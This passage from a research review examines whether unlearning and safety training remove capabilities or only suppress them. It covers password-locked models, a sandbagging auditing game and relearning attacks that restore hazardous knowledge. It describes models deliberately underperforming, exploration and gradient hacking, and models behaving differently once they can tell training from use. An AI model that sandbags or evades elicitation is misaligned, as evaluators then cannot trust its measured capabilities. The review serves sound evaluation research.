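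That work dates from 2024, and later work shows that the shallowness depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a version that introduces the training material in stages. The staged version lowered the probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much overall. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where Qi and colleagues had found little effect, average suppression on the paper's measure was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

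*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if a tester inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a half-written harmful answer, the model's activations at that marker indicate that the answer is harmful. This signal gets clearer the longer the answer has run. The model therefore keeps recognizing harm well into an answer, even where that recognition has only a shallow effect on the output.

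Deeper refusals improve safety because an attacker can't get around them just by supplying the first words of an answer. If anything, though, they make capability testing harder. A model that can refuse at any point in an answer still has whatever knowledge it had before, but a tester who relies on prompts will find less of it.

### A thin layer over a surviving skill

Refusal is a habit of response, so a model's ability to learn it without losing knowledge may be unsurprising. The "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues described in 2023, however, formed over a skill. They studied small models whose skills they knew in advance. They made some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into a model's weights, and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar.

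Jain and colleagues' main example is counting. In one version, a model learned almost exclusively to count the a's in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using data in which there was often, or always, one more b than a's. The model could get those strings right by counting the a's as before and adding one.

After the fine-tuning, the model did badly when asked to count a's. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 well-chosen neurons (the individual units that make up a layer), it could count a's again, and it got worse at counting b's. The deleted neurons were the wrapper, which turned one count into the other. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations, could also still recover the number of a's. An evaluator who saw only the fine-tuned model's answers would have wrongly concluded that it had lost the skill.

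The researchers then trained the models to count a's again and compared them with a control that had only learned to count b's. The fine-tuned model recovered the skill in about 3,000 steps, while the control needed about 4,500 steps, each of them larger. This advantage is modest, and the results of deleting neurons are better evidence that the skill had survived.

The counting data allowed a shortcut, which made a wrapper more likely. A second experiment is closer to suppression as developers practise it. Jain and colleagues took small models that wrote children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. With the most effective of three training recipes and the higher learning rate, 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never seen stories with twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the suppressed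 model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The other two recipes hadn't suppressed twists well.

Jain and colleagues also found that their claim depended on the learning rate, which sets how large a step training takes each time it adjusts the weights. The wrapper pattern was clearest when they fine-tuned at a hundredth of the rate used in pretraining. When they used a tenth of the pretraining rate, some models changed how they carried out the original task.

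### Neurons that hold a fact and neurons that block it

Jain and colleagues had to use deletions and probes to infer where a skill was. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses networks so simple that a researcher can read the knowledge straight from the weights. Each network has two layers and learns a logical rule such as "answer yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on". Each group of inputs represents one fact, and the first layer's weights show which groups the network detects.

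Kodama and colleagues used gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain term, and tuned it so that the network stopped detecting one target group but still detected the others. They then compared the weights encoding the target before and after, using a distance that is 0 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. The distance was 0.000 for the neurons that detect the group, so the pattern for recognising it remained in the weights practically unchanged, even though the network no longer output yes.

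Kodama and colleagues got a very different result from distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first using only data without the target. Here the distance was about 1.0, so the new network had built its own encoding. Further training on the other groups brought the target back in just under half of the gradient-ascent runs and in none of the distilled ones. The contrast shows that the measurement can detect a real replacement and that a low score need not mean suppression. They acknowledge that it is still unknown how much of this holds for networks with billions of weights and thousands of overlapping facts.

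Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. They made it unlearn facts about celebrities, such as which country someone comes from. For each neuron they estimated how much it helped or hindered the correct answer:

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

In this formula, $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$ to question $x$, and the fraction is the rate at which that probability changes with the activation. $A_i$ is positive if the neuron's activation makes the correct answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

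If unlearning erased a fact, the neurons that support the answer should lose their influence. Yang and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO, RMU and a method related to DPO. In most cases, the influence of supporting neurons fell less than the influence of opposing neurons grew. Training had mostly added opposition to the answer and left much of what produced it in place. This is similar to the wrapper in the counting models, but in a model trained on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues propose adding a penalty on new opposing influence to the loss, a kind of term missing from the three formulas above.

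Their estimate is approximate because it describes the effect of a tiny change in an activation, and deleting a neuron is a larger change. They also tested only single facts, not whole capabilities. Results from newer models are at least consistent with theirs. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), versions of Google's Gemma 4 treated with gradient difference and RMU regained much of their WMDP biology score after a standard round of fine-tuning. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes the harmful capabilities left by its method as "suppressed rather than fully erased at the parameter level".

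Blocking can also happen very late in a model's processing. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, trained models of 7 and 13 billion weights to answer "forgot" whenever a question related to a word that the prompt had marked for forgetting. For example, when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, a model was supposed to answer "forgot" if the prompt marked "Paris", but "Paris" if it marked "Japan". The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into a prediction as if that layer were the last. With "Paris" marked, the prediction "Paris" appeared inside the model and changed to "forgot" only in the last layer.

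This experiment shows how little of a model has to change for it to produce convincing denials of knowledge. It doesn't show that unlearning generally suppresses facts without removing them, because this model had to keep the fact for the other prompts.

### Training with larger steps

If small steps leave a skill in place, a developer might try larger ones. In 2026, researchers who work with model organisms (models with a deliberately planted flaw) reported experiments on this. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion weights and is far larger than the models in the studies above.

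In one experiment, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was set to 0 and cats otherwise, but a planted flaw made it mention elephants every time. The researchers tested whether training it only on prompts with the flag at 0, where elephants were correct anyway, would also cure the flaw on prompts that called for cats. The training used answers from another model. It often cured the flaw at a high learning rate but often failed at rates 6 to 30 times lower, even when the researchers trained for at least six times longer than the smaller steps would seem to require, and in some settings fifty times longer.

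Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate can change behaviour that a lower rate leaves intact. This weakens any general claim that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model. A suppression method tested at one learning rate may also have different effects at another.

The training that produced these high rates also made many of the models worse at olympiad problems and at following detailed instructions, as if it had destroyed some of their ability. The researchers then trained these models on a small number of examples from the relevant test, in one case 40 olympiad answers. The answers came from the model before its training or from a weaker model. This often restored most of the lost performance, and the planted flaw mostly did not return.

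Forty worked answers can't teach a model olympiad mathematics, so most of the ability must have survived. The researchers also concluded that the high rates had only shallowly suppressed the abilities, though they added that the question may need deeper investigation. Even a broad drop in capability scores after heavy training can therefore be superficial.

Two features of the experiments limit what they show about dangerous capabilities. The loss of mathematical ability was accidental, and training meant to remove a capability might damage it more thoroughly. The researchers also used LoRA, a common technique that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. An ability is more likely to survive a small correction than training that changes all the weights.

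### What a probe can miss

A probe's failure to find knowledge in a model does not prove that the knowledge has been removed. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer of models treated with RMU. The probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues came close to treating this as proof of removal, taking it as a sign that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

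RMU could also prevent a probe from finding knowledge that the model still has. A probe measures only activations, and RMU pushes those strongly in a random direction from an early layer onwards. A probe placed after that point would find little even if the later layers' weights were unchanged and still held all their knowledge. A probe placed before it may find nothing because the model has not yet computed the answer. Li and colleagues' retraining experiment, in which a related model regained its cybersecurity score, is consistent with this, although they retrained it on the same text used for unlearning.

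Takashiro and colleagues' figures contain an even clearer example. They counted how often the correct answer was the top prediction across a model's layers. When they trained only the last layer of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the score was 0.00 on every dataset, which they describe as aggressive forgetting. But this training left the weights in all the earlier layers unchanged, so it couldn't have erased anything from them.

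Linear probes can also miss information because they detect only what a weighted sum of activations can pick out. A model might store a fact in a nonlinear form, or use it only when answering a different kind of question.

A positive probe result can also mislead, because the probe may be picking up clues that have little to do with the skill. In the story experiment, Jain and colleagues ran the same probe on models trained without any plot twists as a baseline. They also used several methods because each is known to give misleading results on its own. For a dangerous capability, the equivalent baseline would be a model trained without the hazardous material, which a developer with only the finished model doesn't have.

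Kodama and colleagues avoided these problems by reading the weights directly. Nobody can yet read a large language model that way, so the remaining option is to change its weights and see which capabilities return.

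## Experiments with models trained to hide a known capability

Evaluators can look for a suppressed capability by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the task it seems unable to do. They assume that this training will bring out any capability still in the weights, so a copy that keeps failing probably lacks it. They can't check this assumption on an ordinary model, because the copy could fail either because the capability is absent or because the training didn't bring it out.

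Researchers can check whether a test detects a hidden capability by running it on a model in which they hid one themselves. Because they know the capability is there, they can see when the test misses it. The earlier example with 1,000 models used invented numbers for a test's sensitivity, and these experiments can start to replace them with measurements.

### Why fine-tuning should reveal a hidden capability

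The usual argument for fine-tuning comes from *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023), which works out what an evaluator must assume to trust each kind of test. An evaluator who only asks questions must assume that the model isn't gaming the evaluation. Such a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, so a model that can tell it is being tested and has some reason to look weak can answer badly on purpose.

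Supervised fine-tuning penalises wrong answers, so it should remove a model's tendency to underperform. In Hubinger's example, evaluators randomly divide multiple-choice questions about biological weapons into a training set and a test set. They fine-tune the model on correct answers to the first set and score it on the second. The model could keep underperforming only by influencing how training changes its own weights, which researchers call gradient hacking. Hubinger thinks gradient hacking would require such detailed knowledge of the training process that evaluators can probably trust these tests until models are well beyond human ability.

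Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, so evaluators can use it on tasks they can't do themselves. But it can reinforce successful attempts only if the model makes some. Researchers use the term exploration hacking for when a model strategically avoids successful attempts.

Hubinger had deceptive models in mind, but most of the argument also applies to a model with no strategy, such as one that a developer has trained not to give right answers. If the model never gives a right answer, reinforcement learning has none to reward, whether or not the model is withholding them deliberately.

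Some researchers have considered a broader hypothesis, that existing training methods can nearly always get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it and people can check whether it has succeeded. This would include breaking into a well-defended computer, because people can recognise success even if they can't achieve it themselves. One argument for this is that the model already has the knowledge and the check provides a training signal. But people who can't do the task can't demonstrate it, so if the model never succeeds during training, there are no successful examples to train it on. A weaker version of the hypothesis avoids this problem by covering only tasks that people can do. Both versions allow for rare exceptions, and unless evaluators can identify these beforehand, any task the model still fails after training might be one of them.

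Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that fine-tuning can fail for "more boring" reasons than gradient hacking. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so evaluators may have too few to bring out a capability. Demonstrations can also teach a model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On one set of AI research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model trained to imitate the humans might do worse than it could.

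Training may also fail when a model underperforms on only a few tasks. Suppose evaluators train the model on five dangerous tasks and test it on five others. If it underperforms on just one of the ten, and that one is in the test set, the training may never correct it. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question".

The forum post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* offers some indirect evidence about gradient hacking, in which a model resists its own training, here supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It examines attempts to make a model's safety training survive later fine-tuning. One such method, TAR, optimises the weights directly for this purpose, with full control over the training data, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo its effect. A model could influence only its own activations and outputs, so resisting fine-tuning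 should be even harder for it. The post acknowledges that such methods may improve, and a commenter adds that a behaviour tied to a specific trigger might survive training by people who don't know the trigger.

### Models locked with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested the assumption on models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They trained each model on two kinds of example:

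$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(x,y)\mid y\sim\pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\,y)\mid y\sim\pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem and $y$ is an answer. In the first set, the answers come from a weak model, $\pi^{\text{weak}}$. In the second, the password surrounds the problem and the answers come from a strong source, $\pi^{\text{strong}}$. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a remark about flowers or a series of chess moves, so the model had to learn to respond to the right one.

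The trained model looks weak to anyone without the password. Experimenters use the password to measure how well it can do, and they treat that score as the ceiling for every attempt to unlock the hidden capability.

The locked models had about 7 billion weights and came from the Deepseek and Mistral families. Most imitated Pythia-1B, a much smaller and weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues used four main tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 competition mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code whose mistakes the model had to explain, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They used 30% of each collection for unlocking and another 20% to measure the results.

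Good demonstrations made unlocking easy. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for programming and mathematics. The strong source had also trained on GPT-4's answers, so the demonstrations were close in style to what the locked model had learned to write when given the password.

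Recovering the hidden capability on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Many dangerous-capability suites use the same format, so if an evaluator fine-tunes a model on a handful of multiple-choice questions and sees no improvement, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

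On the code explanations, the models improved quickly but never reached the ceiling, regardless of the number of demonstrations. The reference explanations may have been hard for the models to imitate. When the researchers used answers from the strong source instead, performance came very close to the ceiling. This is one of the ordinary failures Redwood Research describes, since correct demonstrations can still be unsuitable for a particular model.

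The format of a problem could serve as the lock instead of a password. In one variation, the model solved mathematics problems properly in English but poorly in Spanish with a plainer notation for formulas. A few good Spanish examples restored its performance there. This is close to narrow suppression, because the model failed in one format while still showing the skill in another.

### Unlocking one subject by training on another

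Evaluators will rarely have demonstrations for everything a model might be hiding, so Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned on only part of what they had locked. They used 512 examples from one area of mathematics, one level of difficulty or one group of MMLU subjects, and then tested the rest. They also locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, then trained it on only one.

Training on examples from one area usually restored performance as much as training on examples from every area, even when each area had its own password. Results on MMLU varied with the subject. The researchers suggest that giving true answers in general remains more prominent in the model than giving true answers about, say, biology. If so, training the model to answer correctly in one subject also makes it answer correctly in others.

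The result with separate passwords deserves some caution because those locks worked less well. The models did better without the password than they should have, and worse with it. The problem was greatest where the areas were hard to tell apart, such as difficulty levels in mathematics.

Training aimed at some questions can also suppress performance on others. When the researchers left a subject out of the locking data, the model still underperformed on it, and unlocking it took about as many examples as usual.

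### When good answers are not available

Fine-tuning on lower-quality demonstrations recovered less of the hidden capability. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a mediocre solver, the models did better than Llama-7B but often fell far short of the ceiling, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. The researchers note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

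The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. In the simplest method, the model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation, provided that the locked model sometimes succeeded before this training. It worked less well in mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solves so few problems that there were hardly any correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the locked model produced random text.

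Low starting scores may therefore hinder reinforcement learning on a model that a developer has trained against a test suite. The more thoroughly that training has suppressed the right answers, the fewer there are for reinforcement learning to reward. In these experiments, it often helped to fine-tune the model first on a few examples of intermediate quality.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more techniques in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), also on password-locked models. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), the techniques included prompts with worked examples, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning, and methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

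### An auditing game

In all these experiments, the people trying to recover the hidden capability knew it was there, but a real evaluator doesn't know this in advance. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, therefore set up a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared ten models, five for a trial game and five for the final. In each set, two models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password or trigger, and three were benign. A blue team had to identify which models were hiding a capability and on which tests.

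In the trial game, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, and wrongly accused none of the benign models. The model they caught had learned from examples written under instructions to underperform, and some of its mistakes were obviously intentional.

For the final, the red team trained two copies of Llama-3.3-70B, Cedar and Oak, to imitate the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the prompt described the available tools in the usual layout. The red team also gave two of the three benign models odd habits as distractions, such as using too many double negatives. The third, Yew, was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing.

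The blue team first had 160 working hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 hours in which they could fine-tune them. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | What the red team had made | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | hides ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | hides hacking ability | 93% | 49% |
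| Baobab | benign, uses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign, small model with idle layers | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team correctly accused Oak of hiding a capability, but it also accused all three benign models. It wrote that Cedar, which was hiding a capability, was the only model that should be deployed. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded confidence, but the team still clearly leaned the wrong way on these four models. Cedar made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model, and the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Yew, a benign model, looked suspicious because the team expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

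Various prompts also failed to separate the two groups. Some, including prompts unrelated to the task, raised the scores of benign models more than Cedar's. Linear probes for deception pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

A low score and a clean transcript together are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A developer could produce both by training a model to fail the tests the way a weaker model would, even without intending to deceive anyone.

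### One demonstration and its false alarms

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single transcript in which a stronger model, Claude, solved a problem from the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tests, and the team correctly reversed its verdict. After this training, Cedar always scored higher than it did with its password.

The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, because it now missed Oak. The team had run out of time to prepare a demonstration of a hacking challenge, so it fine-tuned Oak on reasoning and programming tasks instead. Oak's hacking score didn't change, and the team became less suspicious of the model. When the researchers later trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, the score rose by about 35 percentage points.

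Oak's results seem to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that unlocking one subject unlocks others. The reason may be that their models underperformed on the subject used for training as well as on the others, so the training had underperformance to correct, while Oak was already doing close to its best on reasoning and programming. Cedar, which underperformed broadly, behaved like Greenblatt and colleagues' models. A single demonstration on science questions raised its hacking score by 17 points.

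If this explanation is right, an evaluator who fine-tunes the model only on neighbouring tasks it already does well can't rule out narrow suppression. The training has to include some of the material the model appears to have lost. For a dangerous capability, this means preparing correct answers to dangerous questions.

The blue team also trained models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model improved on the tests and most scores declined. Earlier studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues', had found that such training could unlock hidden capabilities, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the tests. An evaluator who tests a version of a model that never refuses may therefore still be measuring a suppressed capability.

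Fine-tuning also raised the scores of models that were not hiding a capability. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the blue team continued to believe that Baobab was sandbagging. One demonstration also raised the unaltered small Llama's score on a reasoning test by 10 points. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so most models could reach nearly 100% by repeating the winning moves from the demonstration.

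Even Oak's improvement was partly misleading. Giving Oak its password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35. Much of the gain from training must therefore have come from something other than removing the lock, such as learning how to approach the challenges. The blue team also kept whichever checkpoint scored highest on the test, which would tend to inflate any model's score.

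A jump in score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that someone suppressed the capability. This may matter little for judging danger, since a model that becomes capable after one example is dangerous whatever the reason. But it matters a great deal for a claim that the capability was removed, because the developer needs to know whether fine-tuning restored the capability or taught it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus for now on bringing out full performance and treat detecting sandbagging as a harder problem. Their training brought out full performance in both sandbagging models in the final.

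Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often such methods fail in general. All their tests also had clear right answers, so the game doesn't show how well evaluators would perform on open-ended research, where even writing one good demonstration may be difficult.

### Teaching with a weaker supervisor

Evaluators may soon face models that perform better than any source of demonstrations the evaluators have. Ryd and colleagues, from the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic, studied this case in 2026. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports the results.

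The red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers to olympiad mathematics, science and programming questions when instructed to in the system prompt. The model did so up to 90% of the time. The blue team had to restore the model's performance with help from a weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or the still weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The weaker model could write example answers for supervised fine-tuning or judge the sandbagging model's answers for reinforcement learning. The blue team also had ten answers that it knew to be correct.

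Reinforcement learning alone failed almost every time. The model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weaker judge, so its reward rose without any gain in accuracy. Training on only the ten verified problems avoided relying on that judge but still failed, because the model almost never produced a correct answer.

Supervised fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers recovered 85 to 94% of full performance when that model was GPT-4o-mini, but only 40% in mathematics when it was Llama-3.1-8B. When the blue team followed this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, it recovered 88 to 99%, even with Llama-3.1-8B as the supervisor. According to The Decoder, the fine-tuning disrupted the model's habit of answering wrongly, so reinforcement learning had some correct answers to reinforce. Hubinger had proposed this order in 2023 for tasks where humans can provide only weak examples.

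Supervised fine-tuning on the ten verified examples alone recovered 83 to 99% of the hidden capability. The more elaborate procedure may therefore add little for an evaluator who can get even a few reliable expert answers.

These figures depend on the model being unable to tell training from later use. When the researchers gave it cues that distinguished the two, recovery with the weaker supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly during training but still underperformed afterwards. Evaluators therefore have to use the same prompts and formats in training as in later use.

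Jang and colleagues have since shown that some models can be trained to resist attempts to elicit a capability through reinforcement learning, although supervised fine-tuning still quickly recovered it.

### Whether a deliberate lock is easier to open

The main objection to all these experiments is that the researchers hid the capabilities themselves. A capability that disappears in some other way might be much harder to restore with fine-tuning, in which case the experiments make fine-tuning look more reliable than it is.

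Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden capability may have been unusually easy to recover in their locked models. The models could follow a simple rule, giving good answers with the password and bad ones without it. The researchers had also specifically trained the strong behaviour, which may have made it easier to recover than a capability that a model picked up incidentally. In two of the four main tasks, even fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised the locked model's score, so some of the locks were slightly fragile.

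They tested one part of the objection directly. Because fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes, they compared models locked by fine-tuning with models locked from the start of training. These were tiny networks of 18 million weights that applied a sequence of simple functions to four digits. The models locked from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but that number was still small, and all of them eventually unlocked. This supports the objection, but the difference is modest, at least in networks of this size.

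Redwood Research gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to recover capabilities hidden in other ways. If a model has a skill but something keeps it from using that skill, removing the obstacle is a simple change that training should find quickly, whatever the obstacle is. Success on a varied set of hidden capabilities would be good evidence for this view, but the published cases are still rather similar, because in each one someone trained a model to underperform. Such experiments also can't reveal a capability beyond the level experimenters already know how to elicit.

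The objection that these experiments rely on artificial blocks applies less strongly to training against a test suite. Researchers who worry about scheming want to know about models that underperform for reasons of their own, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models might adapt to resist elicitation. A model that a developer has trained to fail certain questions also has an artificial block, and usually has no reason to resist its removal. Taylor and colleagues list shallow unlearning among the practices that could instil sandbagging by mistake.

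Password-locking also differs from training against a test suite because its training data includes good answers to prompts containing the password, so the model keeps practising the capability while it learns to hide it. A developer who wants a model to lose its knowledge of cell biology includes no such practice. This training may damage the knowledge as well as block it, and a single demonstration might then restore much less. The recoveries from one or ten examples therefore show how easily a capability can return when training has deliberately preserved it.

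An unlearned model also has no password that researchers could use to measure what it can still do. When they try to restore its knowledge by fine-tuning, they have to compare its score with the original model's, and they need another way to tell whether the fine-tuning unlocked the knowledge or taught it again.

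## Experiments on unlearning: asking again in other ways, and retraining

Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by two scores. The score on WMDP, Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, should fall to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, while the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, should stay the same. From 2024 onwards, several groups took models that came close to this standard and tried to recover the hazardous knowledge.

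### What the private questions can rule out

To write the questions in WMDP, Li and colleagues began with the stages of an attack, such as finding a weakness in a computer system or obtaining a pathogen, and asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. They expected a model that unlearned these subjects to also lose related knowledge that is more dangerous. For example, research on making existing pathogens more dangerous is a step towards designing new viruses, so unlearning that research should also remove much of the knowledge needed to design them. They reasoned that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help a malicious user.

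That is a fair inference for a model that nobody has trained to score low. But RMU trains a model to score low by pushing its activations on hazardous text in a random direction. It lowered Yi-34B's biosecurity score from 75.3% to 30.7%, while its MMLU score fell by only two points. Mixtral-8x7B, another open model, dropped from 74.8% to 34.0% and lost about one point on MMLU.

Zephyr-7B's score also fell on the 122 biosecurity questions that Li and colleagues had kept private. Its score on these was close to its score on the public questions both before and after RMU.

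This is good evidence against narrow suppression, since a model that had only learned to fail the published questions would still have done well on the private ones. But it can't distinguish broad suppression from removal, because RMU disturbs the activations on any text about dangerous biology, including the private questions.

### Asking in other words and other languages

One way to look for a block is to ask the same question in a form that might not trigger it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried this on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B after applying RMU or LLMU. Like gradient difference, LLMU raises the model's loss on the unwanted text. It also penalises changes in the model's behaviour on harmless text. They used both methods to try to remove knowledge of WMDP's hazardous subjects and, separately, of all biology, using Wikipedia articles for the latter.

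Researchers replaced technical terms with everyday words, turned questions into poems, added filler text, and translated questions into other languages. They also put five answered questions from an unrelated subject, such as high school physics, before the test question.

Their abstract reports that five worked examples or simple rephrasing can raise accuracy more than tenfold. In their table of results, however, all the gains of that size come from translating the questions, and all are for one model, the LLMU version of Llama, which started near zero. Its accuracy rose from 3.0% to 37.4% when the biosecurity questions were translated into Hindi, and from 1.0% to 17.8% when the cybersecurity questions were translated into Farsi. The largest listed gain from five worked examples was 3.5-fold, from 7.4% to 25.9%.

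These ratios overstate the evidence that knowledge survived. A model that picked letters at random would score 25%, and the treated models scored far less because they often gave no usable answer. A rise from 1.0% to 17.8% may mean only that the model has started choosing letters again. Scores are evidence of surviving knowledge only when they rise clearly above 25%, as in the Hindi result.

Accuracy on the questions the models did answer is more informative. On biosecurity questions in English, the LLMU version of Llama gave a usable answer to only about one in twenty, but 59% of those answers were correct. In Hindi, it answered about three-quarters of the questions and got 49% of those right. Even if the few it answered in English were unusually easy, LLMU had mostly stopped the model from answering and had left much of the knowledge in place.

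RMU held up much better against prompts. No rewording lifted either RMU model above 30% on WMDP. Doshi and Stickland report the best result from many attempts, so even that figure overstates how well the prompts worked. When the RMU version of Llama did answer a biosecurity question, it was right about 30% of the time, with or without help. A tester who could only ask questions might reasonably have concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge.

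### Retraining on ordinary web pages

Doshi and Stickland then fine-tuned the same models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages not selected for biology or hacking. The table gives the biosecurity scores at each stage, in per cent.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Best prompt | After training on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 66.2 |
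| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 72.0 |

The last row is a clear case of broad suppression. No prompt raised the model's score to the level of guessing, yet training on miscellaneous web pages restored its full score. The cybersecurity scores also returned to within a point of their original values. Doshi and Stickland trained for 1,000 steps, but when they repeated the experiment with general biology, 100 steps were usually enough.

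It is much more likely that the short training run on web pages disturbed whatever was blocking the answers than that it taught the models the material again. The pages would have included some biology, but it is hard to believe that they taught all four models almost exactly as much about dangerous pathogens as they had known before.

Other researchers found the same thing at about the same time. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning on a few unrelated examples could almost completely undo unlearning. *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge with small amounts of harmless data. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that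 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the leading unlearning methods of the time.

If a model's score recovers quickly during retraining, that suggests it kept the capability, but it is hard to judge what counts as quick. If a score returns after 100 steps, a tester would want to know how many steps a similar model would need if it had never had the knowledge. Jain and colleagues had such a control for their story-writing models, but nobody has a version of Llama 3 trained without text about pathogens. The speed of recovery is even harder to interpret if the retraining text covers the same subject as the test, because the text may contain the answers.

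### A definition of removal

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids this problem. They first defined what counts as removing a fact.

Their example is the year the World Health Organization began, which was 1948. If it had been 1949, the training text would have given that year instead, and the trained model's weights would have been slightly different. An unlearning method has removed the fact if the weights it produces no longer depend on which year was correct. They may still vary by chance between training runs, but not predictably with the answer.

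In symbols, $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the model's weights after the original training, and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger count the fact as removed if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone examines the weights, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

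$$I(U(\theta), Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta))$$

If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely to begin with, the uncertainty $H(Y)$ is one bit. Weights that let an examiner determine the year with certainty carry one bit of information about it. Weights that always let the examiner be 90% sure carry about 0.53 bits, and weights that leave the odds at fifty-fifty carry none.

This standard rules out any trace of the answer in the weights, including traces that nobody yet knows how to read. A model that reliably avoids saying 1948 also fails, because the avoidance reveals the answer. Gradient difference can produce this kind of avoidance.

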